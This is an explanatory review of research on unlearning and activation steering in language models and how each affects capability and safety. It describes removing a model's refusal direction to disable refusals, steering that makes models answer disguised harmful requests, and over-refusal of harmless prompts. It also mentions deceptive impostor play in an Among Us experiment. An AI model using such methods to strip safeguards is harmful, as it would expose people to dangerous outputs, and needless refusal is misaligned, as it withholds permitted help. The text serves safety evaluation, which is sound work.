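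The unlearned models they tested did not manage this. A model unlearned through preference training answered well when a prompt mentioned only remembered authors, but often refused the whole prompt when it also mentioned a forgotten one. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors, had the same problem. Gradient ascent was more stable, but its answers were worse to begin with.

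The experiment did not include RMU. In a model trained with RMU, activations on later tokens depend on earlier tokens through attention, so a targeted question could well disrupt an ordinary one that follows it. *BLUR* also reports that popular unlearning methods perform poorly on prompts that combine the two kinds of question. People often ask several things at once. For example, a nurse might ask about an outbreak and next week's staff rota in the same message.

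### Newer methods that claim a lower cost

Dang, Hoang and colleagues propose adding random noise during training so that single words no longer trigger the disruption. They report that this makes unlearned models much more reliable on harmless questions that contain targeted terms, without weakening the unlearning or general performance. The noise can be combined with different unlearning methods, so a developer could add it to RMU and repeat the altered MMLU test.

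*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces UUE, a method based on null-space projection. Such a projection aims to allow only weight changes that have no effect on the retain set's activations, whereas RMU only penalises those effects. On Zephyr-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5B, UUE did better than RMU on both measures, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. But the experiment again used Wikitext as the retain set and measured usefulness by an average MMLU score. The projection can protect only what the retain set represents, and RMU also did well on these measures before anyone added a targeted term to the questions.

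A simpler alternative is to block hazardous questions without changing the model's weights. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such questions, using half of the WMDP and MMLU test questions. On the other half, the classifier kept Zephyr's virology score at 49.4 per cent and its computer security score at 66.0, compared with 25.9 and 45.0 under RMU. It blocked biosecurity questions about as well as RMU but was much less effective on cybersecurity, where the score fell only to 39.8 per cent. It also had more false alarms elsewhere, and its overall MMLU score of 54.1 and MT-Bench score of 6.45 were both lower than RMU's.

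Thaker and colleagues are cautious about their result because the classifier had seen questions of the same type as those in the test. When they trained it on the WMDP papers and documents instead, it did no better than chance on the questions. ECO's classifier for WMDP had relied on an even less useful clue, the subject name that the testing software put before each question. Many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. Without the subject name, the classifier's accuracy was 37 per cent, worse than guessing between the two groups.

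## Steering along the refusal direction: unchanged benchmarks and changed safety behaviour

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, unlike circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and RMU. The natural vector to add for safety is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Their seemingly reassuring benchmark results come from models with the direction removed, whereas a defence would add more of it.

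### A difference between two averages

The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after each instruction. The refusal direction, r, is the average activation on the harmful instructions minus the average on the harmless ones, at a given layer and token position.

If a model doesn't recognise a harmful request because of its wording, adding r moves the request's activations towards those of plainly harmful requests and makes the model more likely to decline. Adding r also moves the activations of harmless requests in this direction. When Arditi and colleagues added r at a strength of 1, their models began to refuse everyday instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

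Removing the direction from a model disables its refusals.

### Benchmark scores without the direction

To check whether removal also damaged the models, the team compared each modified model with its original on six benchmarks, including tinyHellaSwag, a 400-item sample of HellaSwag. The averages below are over the 13 models.

| Test | Average change (points) | Largest fall (points) | Models whose score fell |
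|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) | 9 of 13 |
| Winogrande | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) | 8 of 13 |
| tinyHellaSwag | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama-3 8B) | 7 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) | 13 of 13 |

The average loss on the five tests other than TruthfulQA is well under one point. Arditi and colleagues describe most of the differences as indistinguishable from noise, and report that nearly all the new scores lie within the 99 per cent confidence interval of the original. That standard is lenient, because the interval for Llama-3 8B on GSM8K extends about 3 points either side of the original score, so a loss of 2.9 points would have counted as no change. Across the five tests, 43 scores fell and 20 rose. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions, but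 the larger number of falls suggests a small real loss.

Qwen 7B is a clear exception. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent, which means it solved about 83 fewer problems, or 13 per cent fewer than before. The drop is 3.3 standard errors even when the two runs are treated as independent samples. Its MMLU score also fell by more than chance would explain, as did Yi 34B's scores on MMLU and Winogrande. A developer couldn't have predicted Qwen 7B's GSM8K loss from the other models, since the next smaller and next larger Qwen models lost 1.0 point or less.

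All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA. The test has only 817 questions, so a 3-point fall on one model could be noise, but a fall on every model is hard to explain as noise. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which a model with safety training may well answer differently from one without it. Earlier researchers who fine-tuned away a model's safeguards also saw TruthfulQA scores fall.

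The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the loss harmless. In one of the team's examples, both models are asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrects the false premise, while the modified model suggests reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic. The original answer wasn't a refusal, so the direction evidently also affects whether the model challenges a false claim. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

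### Language-modelling loss

Benchmarks measure only whether answers are right, so the team also measured cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of a text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Removing the refusal direction changed the loss on The Pile, a large collection of web text, by less than 0.03 for every model. On answers that the original models had written, the loss rose for all 13 models. For Llama-3 8B it rose from 0.195 to 0.213, so the typical probability of the next token fell from 82 to 81 per cent. Part of the rise in loss is expected, because a model usually predicts its own writing better than an altered copy does.

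The team also tried shifting every activation away from refusal by a fixed vector. This suppressed refusals about as well as removing the direction, but it raised the loss on the models' own answers to between two and four times the original. For Llama-3 8B, the typical next-token probability fell to 64 per cent. According to the team, harmless activations already lie on the non-refusing side, so a fixed shift pushes them far outside the range the model normally uses.

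### How the team selected the direction

Arditi and colleagues calculated a difference of averages at every layer and several token positions, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and rejected any whose removal changed the model's next-token probabilities on 32 harmless instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1.

Benchmark scores therefore drop so little partly because of this selection. The experiments show that each model has a direction that can be removed with little effect on its scores, and the team call their work an existence proof. The experiments don't show that this holds for every difference of averages, so a developer who skips the selection step can't rely on these benchmark scores.

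The divergence check gives limited protection because the team measured divergence only at the first token of the answer, so it can miss damage that builds up over a long calculation. The direction selected for Llama-2 13B had the highest divergence of any model's, 0.092, yet the model lost nothing on MMLU and 0.3 points on GSM8K. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, although its direction had a lower divergence of 0.069.

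The 0.1 limit applies only to removing the direction. The team also wanted a direction that could cause refusal by itself, so they deliberately chose ones that made the model likely to refuse harmless instructions when added at full strength. A defence that adds such a direction therefore risks refusing harmless users. They tested the models with the direction added on 100 harmless instructions, to confirm that refusals rose, and ran the six benchmarks only on models with the direction removed.

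Later researchers haven't always distinguished between removing the refusal direction and adding it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (March 2026), Goyal and Daumé cited these results among the evidence that steering generally preserves knowledge and mathematical ability. But even if removing the direction barely affects a model's abilities, adding it could still impair them.

### Adding the direction as a defence

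Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how steering a model towards refusal affects its responses to harmless requests. They suspected that a model has more than one refusal direction, because it declines requests for different reasons: a request may be dangerous, lack necessary information, or ask for something a language model can't do. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of request. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

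If the directions also had different effects, a developer could look for one that raises refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. The team tested this on Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B with 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful and harmless prompts that the original model refused, and harmful and harmless prompts that it answered. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose together whichever direction the team added, and both approached 100 per cent at the strengths reported, which were 100 for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama. These strengths aren't comparable because the models' activations differ in size.

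Because of how the team built the test set, the original model makes the right decision on exactly half of the prompts, and so does a model that refuses everything. When steering makes the model refuse nearly every prompt, it has therefore only replaced one kind of error with the other.

The test is harsher than ordinary use. The model already refused half of the test's harmless prompts, and the steering strengths were high because Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts. A weaker vector would cause fewer needless refusals, but the team found the same trade-off across a range of strengths. Each refusal rate is based on 100 prompts, so its standard error is up to 5 points.

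The directions produced different styles of refusal. Some led the model to cite a policy, others to ask for missing information or deflect the question. A request for clarification inconveniences users less, because they can reply and carry on. A developer could choose the direction with the least frustrating style, although detecting refusals by matching phrases would miss many of the softer ones. Joad and colleagues instead used a trained classifier and checked its results by hand.

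### Steering with features and steering on condition

A developer can also steer with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of one average direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In principle, one feature might represent refusal and little else. Joad and colleagues selected the ten features that best separated correctly refused harmful prompts from correctly answered harmless ones, and steered with the average of those features' directions. Refusals and over-refusals again rose together. They also found a core of features common to most kinds of refusal, which may explain why different directions have similar effects.

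Goyal and Daumé left sparse autoencoders out of their experiments. Their reasons include comparisons in which feature steering did worse than simpler vectors, evidence that it can lower general capability, and a finding that autoencoders often contain no clear feature for refusal.

Conditional steering also limits side effects. The program adds the refusal vector only if a detector flags the prompt, and the original model answers all other requests. If the detector flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, steering can't raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by more than 1 percentage point, however strong it is. If the detector flags no MMLU questions, the MMLU score stays exactly the same, even if the vector would ruin every answer it was applied to. An unchanged score is then evidence that the detector raises few false alarms on exam questions, and a developer would have to measure separately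 how the model behaves on the harmless requests that the detector does flag. Those are likely to be borderline requests, which the released circuit breakers also handled badly.

AlphaSteer, a 2025 method, works without the separate detector. It learns refusal steering under a null-space constraint like that of the UUE unlearning method, so it too can protect only the kinds of harmless text that its sample represents. Goyal and Daumé cite AlphaSteer as an example of tuning the steering on disguised harmful requests, and warn that such tuning may not work on new disguises.

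### Three kinds of side effect

Developers can also steer in the opposite direction, to make an overcautious model answer more harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé used this case to show how much a capability test can miss. They call an intervention specific if it changes only what it is meant to change, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same, which they tested with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour, here the refusal of plainly harmful requests, stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same when the kind of prompt changes, for example when harmful requests are worded to get past a refusal. Of the 12 earlier papers on steering and its evaluation that they reviewed, eight had tested general specificity, two control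 specificity, and none robust specificity.

They applied five steering methods to four models. The simplest uses a difference of averages, and the most elaborate first removes from the vector the part it shares with the direction for genuine refusals. In the main experiment, the developers' data or procedure for every method included an explicit safeguard to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the range across the five methods. PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A separate safety model judged which answers were safe.

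| Model | Harmless PHTest prompts answered, before (%) | Change (points) | Change on MMLU (points) | Safe answers to plainly harmful requests, change (points) | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests, before (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | +4 to +10 | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | +4 to +10 | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
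| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 | +16 to +32 | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 | +9 to +18 | −1 to 0 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Steering made all four models more helpful on PHTest, and most methods barely changed refusals of plainly harmful requests. On disguised requests, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. For Llama-3.1-8B, Goyal and Daumé report a drop of 35 to 55 per cent of the original score, which is 19 to 30 percentage points.

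Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the strength of each vector. They compared compliance with harmless and plainly harmful prompts on a validation set, so their choice protected refusal of plainly harmful requests but not of disguised ones. Disguising a harmful request also makes its activations more like those of a harmless one. In the researchers' plots, the disguised requests lay close to the harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking prompts also makes it more willing to answer the disguised requests.

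A developer can easily overlook such a loss because, in ordinary use, customers would notice only that the model refused less often.

The capability results are less reassuring than Goyal and Daumé's summary that steering largely preserves general abilities. They used 500 questions per test, so the minimum detectable difference for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU is about 9 points if the original and steered models' answers are not paired by question. The model originally scored 55 per cent, and lost 7 points when steered with a difference-of-averages vector and 8 with a trained vector. They count neither fall as significant, although both are more than two standard errors by the simple unpaired formula. Perhaps their test also allowed for variation among the three runs they averaged. A 7-point fall still needs a larger test before anyone describes it as no change.

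Goyal and Daumé report one failure as significant. The same kind of trained vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 62 to 33 per cent and its GSM8K score from 19 to 2 per cent. Gemma's GSM8K score couldn't fall because the original model already scored zero, mainly for not formatting its answers as the scoring program required. When they graded the answers more leniently, steered and unsteered Gemma performed about equally.

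### Safety losses from unrelated vectors

A steering vector can weaken refusals even when it is meant to change an unrelated trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for nine traits, such as flattery and self-awareness, and gave them 100 harmful requests, both plainly and in two simple disguises. The share of harmful answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests but often rose by more than 30 on disguised ones. Across all the experiments, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57.

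The cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicts the effect of steering with that vector much better than the trait's meaning does. In the five models larger than 3 billion parameters, the correlation between this cosine and the change in harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the disguises. Vectors that point away from the refusal direction made models easier to misuse, and vectors that point along it made them safer. On the Qwen models, a vector for self-awareness reduced refusals of harmless requests, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them.

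A developer can calculate this cosine in seconds before running any other test, but correcting the problem is harder. When the team removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. Refusal presumably depends on other directions too, as Joad and colleagues' results also suggest.

### Checking the "below 5%" summary

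Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested the steered models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short written answers, to show that the models hadn't become worse at everything. They used three of the vectors, each at strengths of −1.5 and +1.5. They report that performance was "virtually unchanged", with the largest change "typically below 5%".

| Model | MMLU, unsteered (%) | MMLU, six steered settings (%) | TriviaQA, unsteered (%) | TriviaQA, six steered settings (%) |
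|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Of the 72 steered scores, 65 are within 5 points of the original, so "typically" is accurate, but the exceptions are large. Llama-2's MMLU and TriviaQA scores fell in all six settings. Its MMLU score fell by 6.0 points on average, and the largest drop, 8.5 points, was 14 per cent of the original score.

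Many of the unchanged scores are uninformative. On all four Qwen models, the TriviaQA score is the same to one decimal place in every setting. Steering changed these models' MMLU answers and would almost certainly have changed a few TriviaQA answers too, so the vector may not have been active during that test. Gemma's MMLU score of 22.0 is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and Arditi and colleagues measured 51.7 per cent for the same model. A model that picked the same letter every time could get such a low score, and steering wouldn't change it. Excluding these 30 scores, seven of the remaining 42 moved by more than 5 points.

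Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have had trouble with the test, because it scored 20 points lower than the much smaller 3B model. In one setting, steering raised its MMLU score by 12.3 points. The steering vector discourages talk of self-awareness, so it can't have added knowledge of law or chemistry. More likely it changed how the model presented its answers, and the scoring program recognised more of them. A change in presentation could also cause a 12-point fall, and a developer would have to read the answers to find out whether it had.

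The clearest result comes from the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, which lost between 1.3 and 1.6 points on MMLU in every setting. Its score without steering was 82.7, so steering produced about 8 per cent more wrong answers. If the evaluation used the full MMLU test, the average loss is about three standard errors, treating the steered and unsteered scores as independent. Steering with these vectors therefore probably lowers a strong model's capability slightly, and the loss on Llama-2 is substantial.

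None of this undermines the paper's main finding, since a general decline in ability wouldn't make a model answer more harmful requests. The change in safety behaviour also didn't show up in the capability scores. Qwen2.5-14B never lost more than 3.2 points on MMLU, yet it was among the models whose resistance to misuse changed the most.

### Comparing a repaired vector with the wrong baseline

In August 2026, two members of the same team proposed a repair called CAST in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). CAST learns a direction to remove from a steering vector instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. The training aims to make the model with the repaired vector refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model, and harmless requests no more often. It also aims to keep the model's answers to prompts about the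 steered trait close to those it gives with the original vector.

The repair works well against misuse. Averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of requests without steering, 12.5 per cent with the original vectors and 2.3 per cent with the repaired ones. Removing the known refusal direction brought the figure down only to 10.8 per cent. For a developer who has already decided to steer, CAST reduces harmful answers by about four fifths, but one who is still deciding whether to steer needs to know that a model with CAST gives about 50 per cent more harmful answers than the unsteered model.

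The choice of baseline can reverse the result for false refusals. Li and Kasneci measured them on 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The rows below are for Llama-3.1-8B and include corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction.

| Trait and strength | Original vector against unsteered model (points) | Repaired vector against unsteered model (points) | Repaired vector against original vector (points) |
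|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, −1 | +6.05 | +3.20 | −2.85 |
| Corrigibility, +1 | −5.60 | −1.80 | +3.80 |
| Power-seeking, −1 | −1.03 | +1.97 | +3.00 |
| Self-awareness, +1 | −4.40 | −0.20 | +4.20 |

In the first row, the repair appears to reduce false refusals by 2.85 points. Users who had been talking to the unsteered model would see 3.20 points more of them. In the second row the repair appears to make matters worse, although the model still refuses fewer harmless prompts than it did before any steering. The differences are small for a test of this size, since 3.20 points is only 8 prompts. A second table in the same paper also gives a false-refusal change of −1.80 for both corrigibility vectors at +1, which doesn't match the −5.60 above. But whatever the exact values, the arithmetic is the same:

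change from unsteered to repaired = change from unsteered to original vector + change from original vector to repaired.

A paper that reports only the last term includes the capability loss from the repair but omits the loss from steering. The choice of baseline mattered in the same way for LAT.

Li and Kasneci do list both comparisons for false refusals. The omission would matter more for capability, because CAST's third aim is to keep the repaired vector close to the original. If a vector lowered a model's MMLU score by 6 points, as the vectors in the earlier paper did on average for Llama-2, a repaired version could match the original vector's score exactly and still leave the model 6 points below its unsteered score.

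## Steering other behaviours within a capability budget

Developers also steer traits other than refusal, such as honesty, flattery or willingness to accept correction. Researchers usually pick a steering strength for its effect on behaviour and measure the capability loss afterwards. With a capability budget, the developer first decides how many points of accuracy the model may lose, then steers as strongly as that limit allows.

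*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this procedure and then measured abilities that the budget had not covered. The experiment directly tests an assumption behind much of the evidence for representation-level interventions, that a model which keeps its scores on a few standard benchmarks has kept its other abilities too.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Raj used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used version of the difference-of-averages method. It starts from N questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations on the two answers, the steering vector is

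v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

Both answers follow the same question, so much of what is specific to the question cancels out.

Raj steered each of seven behaviours up and down in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The behaviours were sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

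Raj chose the layer on behaviour alone, by finding where steering most changed the probability of the answer showing the behaviour. With the layer fixed, the next step was to try strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in each direction and check every one on about 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. A strength passed if, on all three benchmarks,

lower 95 per cent confidence limit of the change in accuracy ≥ −ε,

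where ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This is stricter than requiring the observed loss to stay within the budget, and it puts the burden of proof where an equivalence test puts it. Of the strengths that passed, Raj kept the one with the largest effect on behaviour, or a strength of zero if none passed.

Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the capability budget on all three benchmarks. Raj did not retune settings that failed.

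| Budget (points) | Combinations left unsteered | Combinations steered | Survived the re-test | Share of steered settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8 |

Across all the frozen settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for tuning and by 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine stayed within the budget.

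The other 15 did not necessarily lower accuracy by more than a point. Suppose a vector changes 5 per cent of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The paired standard error is then 0.58 points, so the lower confidence limit is 1.1 points below zero and the vector fails. With an observed loss of zero, a vector could pass only if it changed fewer than about 4 per cent of the answers between right and wrong. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect these cautious limits. A developer enforcing a 1-point budget would need several times as many questions.

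With a budget of 3 points, sampling noise matters less. The same vector could lose up to 1.9 points in the sample and still pass. Even so, 11 of the 55 settings that passed the capability check on the first set of questions failed it on a new set. A developer who chooses the strongest passing setting tends to pick one that did well by chance on the first set, and only new questions can reveal this. The share that passed the re-test varied by model, from 8 of 14 settings on Mistral to 12 of 14 on Qwen.

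The score loss closest to the budget's limit was often on MMLU for Llama 3.1 and on HellaSwag for the other three models, so a budget based on MMLU alone would have missed many of these losses. Circuit breakers also caused their clearest fall on HellaSwag.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested them on GSM8K and Wikipedia text, neither of which had influenced the choice. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63 per cent, meaning that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 6 per cent, for example from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

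The perplexity result is more precise because it covers 32,768 tokens per model. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, so the average loss is between six and seven questions. If 17 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong, the minimum detectable difference for a single setting would be about 14 percentage points. This low sensitivity helps explain why only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a statistically significant fall on their own. If steering had no effect, chance would produce about one or two such falls.

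All 56 combinations used the same 64 questions, so averaging over them reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to. The standard error of the average would be under 1 point if the results were independent, but it could be as high as 5 if every vector disrupted the same questions. The loss is therefore probably real, but 10 points is only a rough estimate of its size. Raj's scoring program accepted the final number in any format, so changes in answer format are unlikely to explain much of the loss.

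Part of the gap may come from how the tests apply steering. The evaluator reads the model's answer to a multiple-choice question at a single position. When the model writes a GSM8K solution, the vector shifts the activations at every token, and later tokens depend on any slightly worse ones before them. GSM8K losses and rises in perplexity also tended to be larger for vectors that were longer relative to the residual stream.

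Raj had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and raised the length limit to 4,096 tokens for any that ran too long. Even then, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. In a real product, a user would see the text run on until the system cut it off. Raj removed these prompts before an AI judge scored the answers, so the scores leave out the worst failures.

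A vector's effect on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free-form answers. Sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but hallucination, scored from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards it or away from it. A developer who used the hallucination vector to make a model more truthful might therefore lose mathematical ability and get more invented facts. However, nobody had checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

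These results come from a single author's preprint on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They may overstate how much capability is lost through steering, because Raj fixed the layer before looking at capability, and a different layer might have produced the same change in behaviour with a smaller loss. The results also don't transfer directly to retrained models. Llama-3 with circuit breakers lost almost nothing on GSM8K, which tests the ability that declined most here. Still, the results show that a careful test of three benchmarks, with confidence limits and new questions, can miss a large loss on a fourth.

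### Selective steering on a 70-billion-parameter model

A larger model doesn't remove the problem, but the choice of steering rule matters a lot. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion to defend against malicious system prompts that tell the model to hide its mistakes or treat distressed users coldly.

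They compared three rules. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. The other two use a classifier, trained on honest and dishonest answers, to decide which tokens need steering. Let ρ be a token's projection on the honesty direction and m the classifier's boundary between dishonest and honest. If ρ is at or above m, both rules leave the token alone. If ρ is below m, they move it along the direction by

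s − ρ (steer-to-target, StTP),

2α(m − ρ) (steer-to-mirror, StMP),

where s is a fixed target among or beyond the honest activations, and α is the steering strength. With α = 1, StMP reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

The team chose settings that restored the trait as far as possible while an AI judge still rated the text as coherent. They measured capability afterwards, so they did not apply a capability budget when choosing the settings.

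| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty under malicious prompt (0–100) | MMLU with honesty steering (%) | Compassion under malicious prompt (0–100) | MMLU with compassion steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, StMP lost 3.3 points on MMLU and StTP lost 16.4. StTP nearly doubled the share of wrong answers, from 17.8 to 34.2 per cent. StMP's loss was smaller but still raised the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. On the full MMLU test, that loss would be about seven standard errors if the steered and unsteered scores were treated as independent.

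StMP also restored less honesty than StTP. The model scored 93 with an honest system prompt, and the malicious prompt lowered that score by 69 points. StMP recovered 38 of those points and StTP recovered 53. Part of StMP's advantage on MMLU may therefore come from weaker steering. A fair comparison would match the two methods on honesty before comparing their MMLU scores.

Herbster and colleagues attribute StTP's large loss to the classifier's boundary. They trained the classifier on answers to 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and either admitted or concealed it. A chemistry exam question involves neither, but on Llama its activations fall near or below the boundary, so the classifier labels many of its tokens dishonest. StTP then moves each of these tokens all the way to a target that the team set 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. StMP moves a token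 in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so a token just below it hardly moves.

The same rule did little harm on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP lost about 0.6 points on MMLU under honesty steering. The team take this as evidence that the problem lies in Llama's boundary rather than in StTP. It also means that a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. As a quick check before any benchmark, a developer could run a sample of ordinary requests through the model and count how many tokens fall below the boundary.

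Herbster and colleagues also had copies of the model play Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, and steered the impostors towards honesty. The honest side's win rate rose from 49 per cent to 80 per cent with StMP and 95 per cent with StTP. The team attributes the rise to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. That claim holds reasonably well for StMP, but StTP lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so it may also have made the impostors worse at the game.

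### Coherence scores and long conversations

A judge's coherence rating is a poor substitute for a capability test. In an additional experiment, Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from insulting language. Adding the same vector everywhere at a strength of 3 gave a coherence score of 90.5 out of 100, compared with 93.5 for the unsteered model with a normal prompt. On AlpacaEval, the steered model's answers beat the unsteered model's in only 6 per cent of comparisons, where equally good answers would win 50 per cent. The two tests applied the vector at slightly different layers, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but text can evidently stay fluent while becoming much less useful. The win rates for StTP and StMP stayed between 44 and 53 per cent at every strength tested.

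Other damage appeared only over several turns. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, adding the same vector everywhere made the model increasingly repetitive. The share of repeated four-token sequences within a single answer rose from about 4 per cent to about 18 per cent by the ninth turn. With StMP, this share stayed stable. MMLU and AlpacaEval can't detect this problem because each item is a single exchange, and MT-Bench has only one follow-up question.

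Steering did not slow the model down. The time per token differed by about 1 per cent between the unsteered model and the three methods, which is within measurement noise.

### Activations outside their usual region

Two explanations of steering damage have some supporting evidence. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that training leaves a model able to process only activations in or near a certain region. Inputs that the model handles well produce activations there. A small steering step keeps the activation near this region, but a large one can move it so far away that the later layers no longer process it reliably.

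To test this, they measured a vector's effect on the trait separately from its effect on general usefulness, which they call utility. For each question they took two acceptable answers, one with the trait and one without, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the trait, and their sum measures utility, because a model that produces nonsense assigns both answers a low probability.

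On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference changed roughly in proportion to α for small values and then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0, stayed close to that level for small values, and then fell. Beyond a certain strength, steering harder therefore reduces capability further while changing behaviour little. Scaling a change to the weights instead of adding a vector produced curves with a similar shape, so retrained models may face a similar trade-off.

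The measure of utility is narrow, because a steered model could lower the probability of both answers by preferring an equally good third one. Xu and colleagues report that formulas based on their assumption fit the curves closely, but other explanations could predict curves of the same shape. Raj's finding that perplexity rises with the relative length of the vector is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

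### Attention rerouted by steering

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a more specific kind of damage. When a transformer generates a token, each of its attention heads draws on some earlier tokens more than others. The head computes a score q·k/√d for each earlier token, where q is the query vector for the current position, k is the earlier token's key vector, and d is the number of dimensions in each vector. The higher the score, the more attention that token receives.

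Some methods steer by adding a vector r to the query, at a strength λ. This changes the gap between the scores of two earlier tokens, a and b, by

(λ/√d) · r·(kₐ − k_b).

In practice, r raises some tokens' scores more than others, which changes attention. Raising every score equally would leave attention the same. Differences in score have an exponential effect, so lowering one token's score by 0.7 relative to another's roughly halves its attention relative to the other's.

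Language models usually concentrate their attention on a few tokens. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 received 80 per cent of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and more so at higher strengths. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a word problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the prompt included it.

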